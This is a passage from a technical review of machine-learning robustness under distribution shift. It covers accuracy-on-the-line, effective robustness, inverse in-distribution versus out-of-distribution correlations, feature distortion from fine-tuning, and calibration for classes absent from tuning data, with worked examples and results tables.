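$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. With 100,000 inputs it is about 0.003, so nearly every classifier lies on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. At a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, the line predicts these accuracies:

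| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 72.2% | 81.5% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The new domain is harder for every model, but the models keep their order.

The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. In ColoredMNIST, the shift reverses how colour relates to the label, and ordinarily trained models rely on colour. This makes the last term large, and most harmful for the models that use colour most. The derivation also requires the inputs to vary equally in every direction, or at least the shift to preserve their pattern of variation. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the images raised it to 0.93.

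### Effective robustness

Since better models tend to do better everywhere, high OOD accuracy alone doesn't show that a method improves robustness. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. It is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, where the line comes from models trained only on ID data. If the line has slope $a$ and intercept $b$, then

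$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f))+b\big)$$

Pretrained models sometimes lie above the line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models that had not been trained on CIFAR-10, and so had no advantage on the original collection, followed a separate line on which accuracy in the original and the new collection was more nearly equal. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, pretrained models were more accurate on both collections but lay on the ordinary line. On the wildlife camera pictures, fine-tuned models still followed a separate line, possibly because ImageNet contains more varied camera angles.

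Work by Andreassen and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues discuss, followed models through fine-tuning and found that they gained accuracy while losing effective robustness. Readers can easily mistake this for a loss of accuracy elsewhere. Using the line with slope 0.7 and no intercept, take a pretrained model and two invented results of fine-tuning it:

| | Target accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere | Effective robustness |
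|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80% | 80% | +7.8 points |
| Result 1 | 95% | 88% | +0.5 points |
| Result 2 | 95% | 76% | −11.5 points |

The model loses effective robustness in both results, but it gets worse on other domains only in the second. In the first, it gains eight points on other domains, but its effective robustness disappears because its accuracy on the target domain rises even faster.

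### Inverse patterns on tissue slides

Camelyon17 is also the dataset on which Koh and colleagues' tumour classifier did much worse at a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for trade-offs in it that comparisons between architectures might miss. Their experiment had three steps:

1. Take ten networks of the same design (DenseNet-121) that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds, and freeze their features.
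2. Retrain only the last linear layer of each from a random start, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). This gives 1,000 models.
3. Repeat this with a penalty that makes models differ from each other. Each run now trains 24 copies of the last layer together, which gives 24,000 more models.

If $h$ is the list of features for an image and $g_i(h)$ is the largest output of copy $i$, the total loss with the penalty is

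$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ describes which features copy $i$ uses for that image. The product is large when two copies use the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes the copies to use different features. Teney and colleagues set $\lambda=10$ because it produced a wide range of ID accuracies.

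For nearly all of the ten networks, when the last layer was retrained for longer, higher accuracy in the training hospitals went with lower accuracy in the new hospital. Accuracy in the training hospitals varied so little that this pattern was sometimes visible only on enlarged plots. The pattern was much clearer among the models trained with the penalty, which covered a wider range. In several cases, accuracy in the new hospital first rose with accuracy in the training hospitals and then fell, which suggests that training helps in both places up to a point and then fits details of the training hospitals.

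Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too few kinds of model. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had compared many architectures on many datasets and reported no trade-offs. But different architectures often learn similar features, and many studies train every model for a fixed time. To test this explanation, Teney and colleagues kept only their ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with almost the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. Accuracy in the new hospital varied so much between the ten networks that this variation hid the smaller changes within each.

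This experiment shows that extra training on a domain can reduce accuracy elsewhere, but it does not show that these models reached the best possible trade-off. Teney and colleagues point out that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which use additional knowledge about the task, exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment. They also varied only the last layer, because applying the penalty to whole networks takes a lot of computation.

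### Five more datasets

In the same paper, Teney and colleagues trained standard models on five other datasets without the diversity penalty. They used ordinary training and several common variants, such as balancing the classes, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

| Dataset | What changes out of distribution | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of preprints, 172 subject categories | Time period | Clear trade-off |
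| Waterbirds, birds on artificial backgrounds | Link between bird and background reverses | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, toxic and other online comments | Score on the worst group of comments | Noticeable with fine-tuning, minimal with linear probing |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records, readmission or not | Time period | Mostly positive |

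Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse patterns "to different extent". Waterbirds was built to contain a reversal, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. The preprints are stronger evidence because nobody designed that shift. For the portraits, a developer could ignore the trade-off while improving a mediocre model, but not when choosing among the most accurate models.

### How one extra feature reverses the relation

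To explain these patterns, Teney and colleagues analyse a linear model in which some features cause the label and others result from it. Adding another unstable feature always lowers in-distribution error, but they prove that it raises out-of-distribution error if the feature's noise changes enough between domains.

A small case shows how much is enough. Let $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and let $x_2=y+\eta$, where the variance of $\eta$ is $v$. Suppose $v=0.25$ in the training domain. Least squares then gives

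$$\hat y=0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$$

The error of this prediction is $0.2\varepsilon-0.8\eta$, so its mean squared error is $0.04+0.64v$. A model that uses only $x_1$ has a mean squared error of 1 in every domain.

| | $v=0.25$ (training) | $v=1$ | $v=1.5$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

If $v$ rises to 1 in the new domain, the unstable feature becomes four times as noisy, but the model that is better in the original domain is still better in the new one. When $v$ exceeds 1.5, the other model is better. The same two models can therefore show a positive or a negative relation between performance in the two domains, depending on the size of the shift. Teney and colleagues accordingly expect positive relations under mild shifts, negative ones under larger shifts, and poor performance from every model under the most extreme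 shifts.

Besides unstable features, noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows.

### What selection by target accuracy throws away

When accuracy elsewhere rises with accuracy in the target domain, the version of a model that is most accurate in the target domain also does best elsewhere. When accuracy elsewhere falls as target accuracy rises, choosing that version selects against robustness, as it did for IRM on the coloured digits. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, a developer would reject the model that uses only $x_1$ however much held-out data they had from the training domain, because its error there is five times as high. If $v$ is 4 in the next domain, the rejected model would have less than half the error of the chosen one. Stopping training at the epoch with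 the best ID accuracy has the same effect. On the preprints and Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues found that this was generally not the epoch with the best OOD accuracy.

Tuning for ID accuracy can also make research circular. Teney and colleagues discuss a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All of the tuned models had 98–99% ID accuracy, which left almost no variation for OOD accuracy to correlate with. The tuning had already excluded any model that gave up five points of ID accuracy to gain twenty points of OOD accuracy.

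Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalization is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. One such rule is to choose by accuracy within groups, such as images with and without a suspected misleading cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried this on a dataset of follicle images. With correct group labels, the model with the best validation score also had the best test score, although models with similar validation scores still differed noticeably on the test. With group labels from an automatic method called SpRAy, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy's labels may have captured a different cue, such as the size of the follicles. Choosing this way therefore depends on knowing which cue is misleading.

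### Whether a rising line tests robustness at all

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks with a rising line lack the shifts that would reveal the harm from unstable features, so the line doesn't show that such harm is rare in practice. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) describe one such condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, which is that the misleading correlation has to reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise.

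The coloured digits illustrate the argument. The models described earlier follow colour on a fraction $q$ of the images where colour and shape disagree, and colour is right 90% of the time in training. In a test domain where colour is right 80% of the time, they score $75+5q$ percent, so the models that rely most on colour score highest in both domains. The order reverses in a test domain where colour is right only 10% of the time. A benchmark that tests only at 80% would show a perfect positive relation between training-domain and test-domain accuracy among models that differ only in how much they depend on an unstable feature.

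Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will also do well at other hospitals if their archives contain treated patients. But it may miss the condition in undiagnosed patients, the ones a hospital would want the model for.

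Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified and recommend looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic. The label is fair for benchmarks meant to test resistance to misleading features, but not for those meant to represent ordinary deployment. If a developer's next domains resemble the one at 80%, a model that uses colour is the better choice, as a rising line correctly predicts.

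### Chest X-rays from a fifth hospital system

Accuracy in the training domains can also correlate positively with accuracy over a whole test domain but negatively with accuracy on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four hospital systems to detect whether an X-ray showed a finding, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy in the training hospitals and accuracy in the fifth was 0.86 over all the test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

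A method called OODSelect found these images. It records whether each model answers correctly on each test image, then searches for a set of a given size on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse. Other datasets also contained such sets. For each dataset, the table gives the largest set found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between ID accuracy and accuracy on the set.

| Dataset | Test images or texts | Largest set with a negative relation |
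|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, photographs and drawings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Three quarters of the images can show a negative relation even when the whole set shows a strong positive one. Suppose model 1 is more accurate than model 2 in the home domain. On the 77% of images with the negative relation, model 1 scores 60% and model 2 scores 62%. On the other 23%, model 1 scores 90% and model 2 scores 60%. Model 1 then leads overall by 66.9% to 61.5%, because its 30-point lead on the smaller group outweighs its 2-point deficit on the larger one.

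Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that played no part in the search, to address the objection that searching through thousands of images will always turn up some set with the desired property. The negative relation remained, though weaker, when the models used in the search and those used for measurement had entirely different architectures. The correlation stayed positive in random sets of images and was near zero in the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. The selected chest X-rays came from patients with certain pleural conditions more often than X-rays in the test domain as a whole.

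The correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the relation but not its size, since the best and worst models could differ by one point or by twenty. A hospital also could not recognize the selected set as a domain in advance, because finding it requires the correct diagnoses and the answers of many models.

Large vision-language models used without fine-tuning did not show this pattern. Their accuracies on the training domains and on the selected images correlated positively, at 0.94 for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on either set, so both may be OOD for them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the collections are public. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for web-scale training in general,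 which covers so many domains that a test domain meant to be unseen may have been in the training data.

### Driving scenes that no method had seen

To find out how adaptation affects a particular model, someone has to adapt it to a target domain and test it in a third domain, because comparisons between models cannot show this. *Empirical Generalization Study* (Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2023) ran such a test on street scenes, where a model assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian. The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number in at least one of them. The table below averages these scores over the classes and then over datasets.

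In their first experiment, Piva and colleagues gave two adaptation methods (ProDA and SAC) and two generalization methods (WildNet and RobustNet) the same network design and the same 2,975 labelled images from Cityscapes, a uniform collection from cities in and around Germany. The adaptation methods also had 25,000 unlabelled images from the United States (BDD-100K) and around the world (Mapillary). They tested all the methods on three datasets that none had used: WildDash, with difficult scenes from around the world; IDD, from India; and KITTI, from one German city. In the second experiment, Cityscapes and Mapillary swapped roles, so the labelled images were the varied ones.

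| Method | Unseen datasets, uniform labelled data | Unseen datasets, varied labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only, ordinary training | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| ProDA (adaptation) | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| SAC (adaptation) | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| WildNet (generalization) | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| RobustNet (generalization) | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Labels for all three training datasets | 55.5 | 55.5 |

Adapting models to known target domains improved their accuracy in other domains, and improved it more than methods designed for unseen domains did. With the uniform labelled data, ProDA gained 14.1 points on the unseen datasets and 9.1 points on the datasets it had trained on. On the unseen datasets, it also did slightly better than a model trained with labels for every image.

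The generalization methods helped when the labelled images were uniform and hurt when they were varied. Piva and colleagues suggest this is because the methods estimate a dataset's style to suppress or vary it, and a dataset collected from all over the world has no single style.

The adaptation methods had many more images, so the comparison is not on equal terms. ProDA achieved most of its gain with a quarter of the unlabelled images, scoring 53.4 on the unseen datasets. The main practical conclusion is that unlabelled images from varied places helped more than a method designed to work without them.

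The results also show that a model can lose accuracy on its source domain (forgetting) and still improve on unseen domains. In the first experiment, SAC lost 1.4 points on Cityscapes, the source domain, but gained on both targets and all three unseen datasets. A developer who tested only on Cityscapes would have wrongly concluded that adaptation made the model less general.

Training for a narrow target can still reduce accuracy in other domains. Piva and colleagues trained ordinary models on one labelled dataset each. The model trained on Indian streets scored 68.9 in India and averaged 41.0 on Cityscapes, BDD-100K, WildDash and KITTI. The model trained on Mapillary scored 55.0 in India and averaged 53.9 on those four. Mapillary is larger as well as more varied, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

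### Narrow fine-tuning for faces and medical scans

Face recognition is a much narrower target than street scenes. In *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications*, Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2025) tested the original CLIP and three fine-tuned versions on 14 general image datasets. One version was fine-tuned to recognize faces, one to detect photographs that blend two people's faces, and one to detect attempts to fool a camera, for example with a printed photograph.

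The general tests take two forms. In the zero-shot test, the model matches an image to written class names, while linear probing trains a linear classifier on the model's frozen features. A model that does badly only on the zero-shot test has kept useful visual features but lost their connection to language. If it does badly on both, the features themselves have become less useful. Chettaoui and colleagues summarize the change as average performance after fine-tuning divided by average performance before, so a fall from 60% to 45% would give 0.75.

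Fine-tuning for face recognition caused the largest losses. It lowered the larger CLIP model's score on a newer ImageNet test set from about 70% to about 52%. Larger models kept more of their general ability than smaller ones. The drop in ImageNet score is forgetting, because the original CLIP could already classify these images. It doesn't measure how the model would do on faces from an unseen camera or country, where fine-tuning might well have helped.

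The results for streets and faces may differ because adaptation added different kinds of data. ProDA's new images came from more places but were used for the same task, so the unseen streets probably looked more like its training data than before. Training on faces adds nothing that would help a model tell apart the objects in ImageNet, and does nothing to preserve the features that do. The loss may not matter to developers who need only face recognition.

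In medical imaging, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) tested fine-tuning on anatomix, a pretrained model whose features are meant to be stable across domains. One version fine-tuned the whole model, and another fine-tuned only the decoder, the part that turns features into an output. On every dataset, both did worse under domain shift than the paper's method, which kept the pretrained features frozen. Starting from stable features did not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning, possibly because fine-tuning distorts them. The comparison shows that fine-tuning was a worse way to use the pretrained model than the paper's method, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged a previously working system.

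### Fine-tuning against misleading cues

Fine-tuning a model for robustness can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions about images with misleading cues. The share of these questions in the fine-tuning data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and random questions from the original benchmarks made up the rest. The test questions contained kinds of misleading cue absent from the fine-tuning data.

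As the share of misleading questions rose, both models became more accurate on the new kinds of misleading cue and less accurate on questions without one. The paper suggests that the models may have relied on shortcuts for their high scores on ordinary questions. If so, part of the loss is unavoidable, just as a classifier of coloured digits has to lose accuracy in its training domain when it stops using colour. But each added misleading question replaced an ordinary one, so the models also trained on fewer ordinary questions. Keeping the number of ordinary questions fixed while adding misleading ones would show how much of the loss comes from giving up shortcuts.

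## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues found that, across ten datasets, full fine-tuning scored seven points lower than linear probing outside the target domain, although both started from the same pretrained features. They argue that this happens because fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the tuning data more than those of other inputs, while the same head has to work for both. They call this *feature distortion*.

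### Gradients that reach only some directions

They study a model with two linear layers, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, in which the feature extractor is a matrix $B$ and $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the tuning inputs and $Y$ holds their labels, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every tuning input, the last factor gives $Xu=0$, so training leaves $Bu$ at its pretrained value. For example, if all tuning images are grey, fine-tuning this model cannot change its features for colour.

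However, the head applies to every input, and fine-tuning fits it to the changed features. Inputs in directions that the tuning data doesn't cover still have their old features, so the new head is wrong for them.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model takes two numbers as input and has one feature, so it predicts $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. The true weights are (1, 0.75). Pretraining found $(b_1, b_2) = (0.8, 0.6)$, which only needs multiplying by 1.25 to match them. All fine-tuning inputs have $x_2=0$, and the head $v$ starts at 0.

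Linear probing solves $0.8v=1$. This gives $v=1.25$ and total weights of (1, 0.75), which are correct even for $x_2$, where there was no data.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. If the error on the input (1, 0) is $r=vb_1-1$, the gradient of $r^2$ is $2rb_1$ for $v$, $2rv$ for $b_1$ and zero for $b_2$. With very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ therefore grow at the same rate, so $v^2-b_1^2-b_2^2$ keeps its starting value of −1. Since $b_2$ stays at 0.6, $b_1^2=v^2+0.64$. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, at $v\approx0.85$ and $b_1\approx1.17$.

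| Method | Head | Features | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.25 | (0.80, 0.60) | (1, 0.75) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.85 | (1.17, 0.60) | (1, 0.51) |
| Full fine-tuning, head learns ten times as fast | 1.14 | (0.88, 0.60) | (1, 0.68) |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 1.25 | (0.80, 0.60) | (1, 0.75) |

All four models fit the tuning data perfectly. For the input (0, 1), the fully fine-tuned model predicts 0.51 instead of 0.75. Stopping earlier would increase this error, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.85 and never gets close to the 1.25 needed for the correct prediction. Starting from the probed head avoids the problem, since the loss is already zero and there is no gradient.

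The advantage of probing depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had produced (0.6, 0.8), probing would end at (1, 1.33), and full fine-tuning would end much closer to the truth, at (1, 0.73).

### What the proof requires

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of fine-tuning on new data. It holds at every moment of training, so early stopping cannot get around it:

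$$\sqrt{L_{OOD}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $w_*$ holds the true weights and $k$ is the number of features. The other quantities correspond to the conditions under which fine-tuning does badly:

- $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest mean square of the new inputs in any direction. It is positive only if the new data extend in every direction, including those that the tuning data lack.
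- $\cos\theta$ is positive if the pretrained features respond to directions without tuning data.
- $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the correct one. It is usually large when the head starts at random or at zero.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. If it is large, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

The two-dimensional example has fewer dimensions than the theorem formally requires, but the formula still works there. If the new inputs have a mean square of 1 in each direction, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.19 on the root mean squared error, and the actual error is 0.24.

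The proof shows that the model errs whether or not the head gets close to the correct one. If the head stays far from it, the errors occur where the features are unchanged. If the head gets close, a conserved quantity like the one in the example forces the features to change a lot in the tuning directions, and the model errs there.

In the target domain, fine-tuning does better than probing when the pretrained features contain some error, because it can correct the features, while probing generally cannot fit the target exactly. The theory therefore predicts the trade-off that the experiments found. It gives weaker support for probing first and then fine-tuning (LP-FT), because the proof covers only perfect features, for which probing alone would be enough.

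### The ten datasets

The table adds four of the ten shifts to the averages given earlier. Each cell gives accuracy in the target domain, then in the new domain.

| Target → new domain | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 84.5% / 55.5% | 89.4% / 79.7% | 91.6% / 80.7% |
| Animals → other kinds of the same animals (Living-17) | 97.1% / 77.8% | 96.5% / 82.2% | 97.8% / 82.6% |
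| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5% / 32.0% | 49.1% / 36.6% | 51.8% / 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → a new collection made in the same way | 97.3% / 92.3% | 91.8% / 82.7% | 97.5% / 93.5% |
| Average of all datasets | 85.1% / 59.3% | 82.9% / 66.2% | 85.7% / 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten new domains, but the gaps varied widely. Most of the average difference comes from DomainNet and two of the four ImageNet variants, where the gaps were 18 to 24 points. On the satellite images, LP-FT still involved a trade-off, scoring almost five points higher than full fine-tuning in Africa and Europe but almost five points lower in North America.

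Full fine-tuning beat probing in both the target and the new domain when a condition of the theory failed, either because the new domain closely resembled the target, as with CIFAR-10, or because the pretrained features were poor. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older pretrained network that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 96% in the target domain and 71% in the new one, compared with 92% and 66% for probing.

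Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy in the new domains raised full fine-tuning's accuracy there to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of target images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new images by 0.0167. Target features moved more, as the distortion explanation predicts, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model the features in directions without data do not move at all. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, which supports the claim that a good starting head protects the features.

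These experiments compare ways of adapting a model, and most do not show that fine-tuning made a working model worse. Several of the pretrained networks had no head for the task, so they had no initial accuracy on it that fine-tuning could reduce.

### Encoders and decoders in segmentation

Segmentation models label every pixel, and the part after the feature extractor, or encoder, is a whole network called the decoder. Developers usually start the decoder from random weights and train it together with the pretrained encoder. In *Decoupled Finetuning for Domain Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Pahk, Kwon and colleagues trained models on street scenes from a video game and tested them on real ones from Cityscapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary, using the same score as in the earlier driving experiments.

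| Training method | Average score on real scenes |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder together | 40.7 |
| Decoder first, then both | 42.5 |
| Decoder first, then only the encoder | 42.1 |
| Decoder first, then both at a lower learning rate | 45.5 |
| Decoder first, then both, using a running average of the weights | 46.5 |
| Decoupled fine-tuning (DeFT) | 47.9 |

Training the decoder first, the equivalent of LP-FT, gained only 1.8 points. Pahk and colleagues argue that the damage continues afterwards. An encoder that has overfitted to the game gives the decoder features that suit only the game, and the decoder's gradients then make the encoder overfit further.

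DeFT interrupts this loop by training two copies of the model. Gradients update the encoder in one copy and the decoder in the other. The remaining part of each copy changes slowly, as a running average of the corresponding gradient-trained part in the other copy. The final model combines the two slowly changing parts.

The results support making smaller, slower changes more clearly than they support separating the two parts. Compared with training the decoder first and then both parts, the running average alone gained 4.0 points, and cutting the learning rate to about a third gained 2.9. Using the running average and also separating the two parts gained another 1.4 points over the running average alone.

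### When pretraining missed a feature

Freezing good features is not enough if the target task needs a feature the model didn't learn in pretraining. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a network that already has $m$ correct features and needs one more. Each feature is a neuron that outputs zero for negative values, and the correct head gives every feature a weight of 1. The network has a spare neuron with very small random weights.

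In this analysis, the head learns much faster than the features, so it always fits the current features as well as possible. A neuron's direction then changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length, so the small spare neuron turns towards the missing feature before the others have moved noticeably. Learning the missing feature this way takes a number of examples that grows with the number of inputs but not with $m$, which is too few to learn all the features from scratch. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and orthogonal features.

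In this setting LP-FT does not reach zero error on new data. While one feature is missing, the best head compensates by weighting the others differently. With ten known features and unlimited data, probing gives each a weight of about 1.08 instead of 1. Fine-tuning then starts from a head that fits the current features but is wrong for the complete set. A head with a higher learning rate can keep adjusting as the missing feature emerges. In practice the better choice may depend on the task, since Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT worked better on Living-17 than raising the head's learning rate.

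How easily a network changes its features also depends on the size of its weights. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study networks whose prediction is $\sum_d\beta_dx_d$, where each coefficient $\beta_d$ comes from one weight in each of two layers. With little tuning data, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Training selects the set with the smallest penalty, and the penalty depends on the starting weights. Suppose the only tuning example has the input (1, 2) and the label 1, and pretraining found the coefficients $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$. The three extreme penalties then give different results:

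| Penalty | Coefficients after fine-tuning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_d\beta_d^2/\lvert p_d\rvert$ | (0.69, 0.15) | Reuses pretrained features |
| $\sum_d\lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | (0, 0.50) | Uses as few features as possible |
| $\sum_d\beta_d^2$ | (0.20, 0.40) | Ignores pretraining and uses all features |

Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights fully produces both a preference for pretrained features and a preference for few features. Intermediate settings produce some of each. One way to reach them is to make the early layers' weights small relative to the later layers' weights before pretraining.

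They tested this by pretraining an image network on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuning it on the other two. Smaller early layers improved accuracy on new images of those two classes, though not consistently across settings. Resetting the head to smaller values before fine-tuning also helped with intermediate amounts of data. This may not contradict the two-dimensional example, where a head that started at zero caused the distortion, because that distortion appeared only on inputs outside the fine-tuning task, while these accuracies are for the task itself. A small head may therefore help in the target domain and hurt elsewhere.

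### Target data with missing classes

So far the tuning data have contained every class, but a wildlife camera at a new site may record only some of the local species before its owners adapt the model. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Holistic Transfer*. Their model has learned all the classes in a source domain and is tuned on target data that cover only some of them, but it has to recognize all of them in the target domain.

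The experiment used Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 classes of object in four styles. A model was trained on all 65 classes in one style, adapted with 30 of them in a second style, and tested on all 65 in the second style. The table averages the results over six pairs of styles.

| Model | All 65 classes | The 35 absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 63.9% | 65.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 53.5% | 22.4% |
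| LP-FT | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the last layer frozen | 64.3% | 43.4% |
| Best method of Tu and colleagues | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Full fine-tuning with all 65 classes | 84.1% | 84.5% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in the domain it was meant to help. The best method trains several copies of the model, each on data with a few more classes removed, and averages their changes. Averaging keeps the changes that adapt the model to the new style, which all copies share, and partly cancels those that teach each copy not to predict a different set of classes. Penalties that preserve the model's earlier scores for absent classes and the variety of its features improve the result further.

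Accuracy on the classes used for fine-tuning can be misleading. On images from wildlife cameras at 21 new locations, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the species in the tuning data from 35.7% to 51.1%, but lowered accuracy on other species from 26.4% to 1.9%. The apparent improvement came from the model no longer predicting those other species. When Tu and colleagues allowed the models to choose only among the tuning species, the original model scored 58.4% and the fine-tuned one 52.7%.

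Such errors can be dangerous. In another test, CLIP was fine-tuned on six harmless kinds of fungus and then shown six similar poisonous kinds. It labelled 96.7% of the poisonous fungi harmless, up from 46.7% before fine-tuning. The paper's own method lowered this only to 83.3%.

### The calibration account

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, argue that a fine-tuned model can still tell the absent classes apart, and that the fault lies in its output scores. They split the probability of an absent class $c$ into two factors:

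$$p(c\mid x)=p(\text{absent}\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,\text{absent})$$

They found that fine-tuning damages only the factor $p(\text{absent}\mid x)$, the probability that the image belongs to any absent class. When the model chooses only among the absent classes, its accuracy rises in the first few passes through the data and then stays stable.

The features were tested without the head by averaging each class's features over held-out target images and assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average. On Office-Home, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the absent classes from 73.7% to 75.8%. On two ImageNet variants (drawings and other renditions, and sketches), it rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. Computing the averages requires labelled images of the absent classes, so the test shows what accuracy the features make possible but doesn't provide a usable classifier.

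The repair is to add a constant $\gamma$ to the score of every class absent from the tuning data. Suppose only chair was in that data, and a picture of a kettle gets the scores kettle 5, lamp 3 and chair 7. The model predicts "chair". With $\gamma=3$, the scores become 8, 6 and 7, and it predicts "kettle". The constant cannot fix mistakes among absent classes, because it leaves their order unchanged. It can also introduce errors on pictures of chairs if chair originally outscored an absent class by less than 3.

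Developers have to choose $\gamma$ without data from the absent classes. Mai and colleagues offer two methods. One uses the tuning images to measure how much lower the absent classes score than the incorrect tuning classes. The other splits the tuning classes into two groups, treats one as absent and finds the $\gamma$ that balances the two groups' accuracies. Each table cell gives accuracy on the tuning classes, then on the absent classes.

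| Model | Two ImageNet variants | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% / 23.8% | 61.8% / 65.5% |
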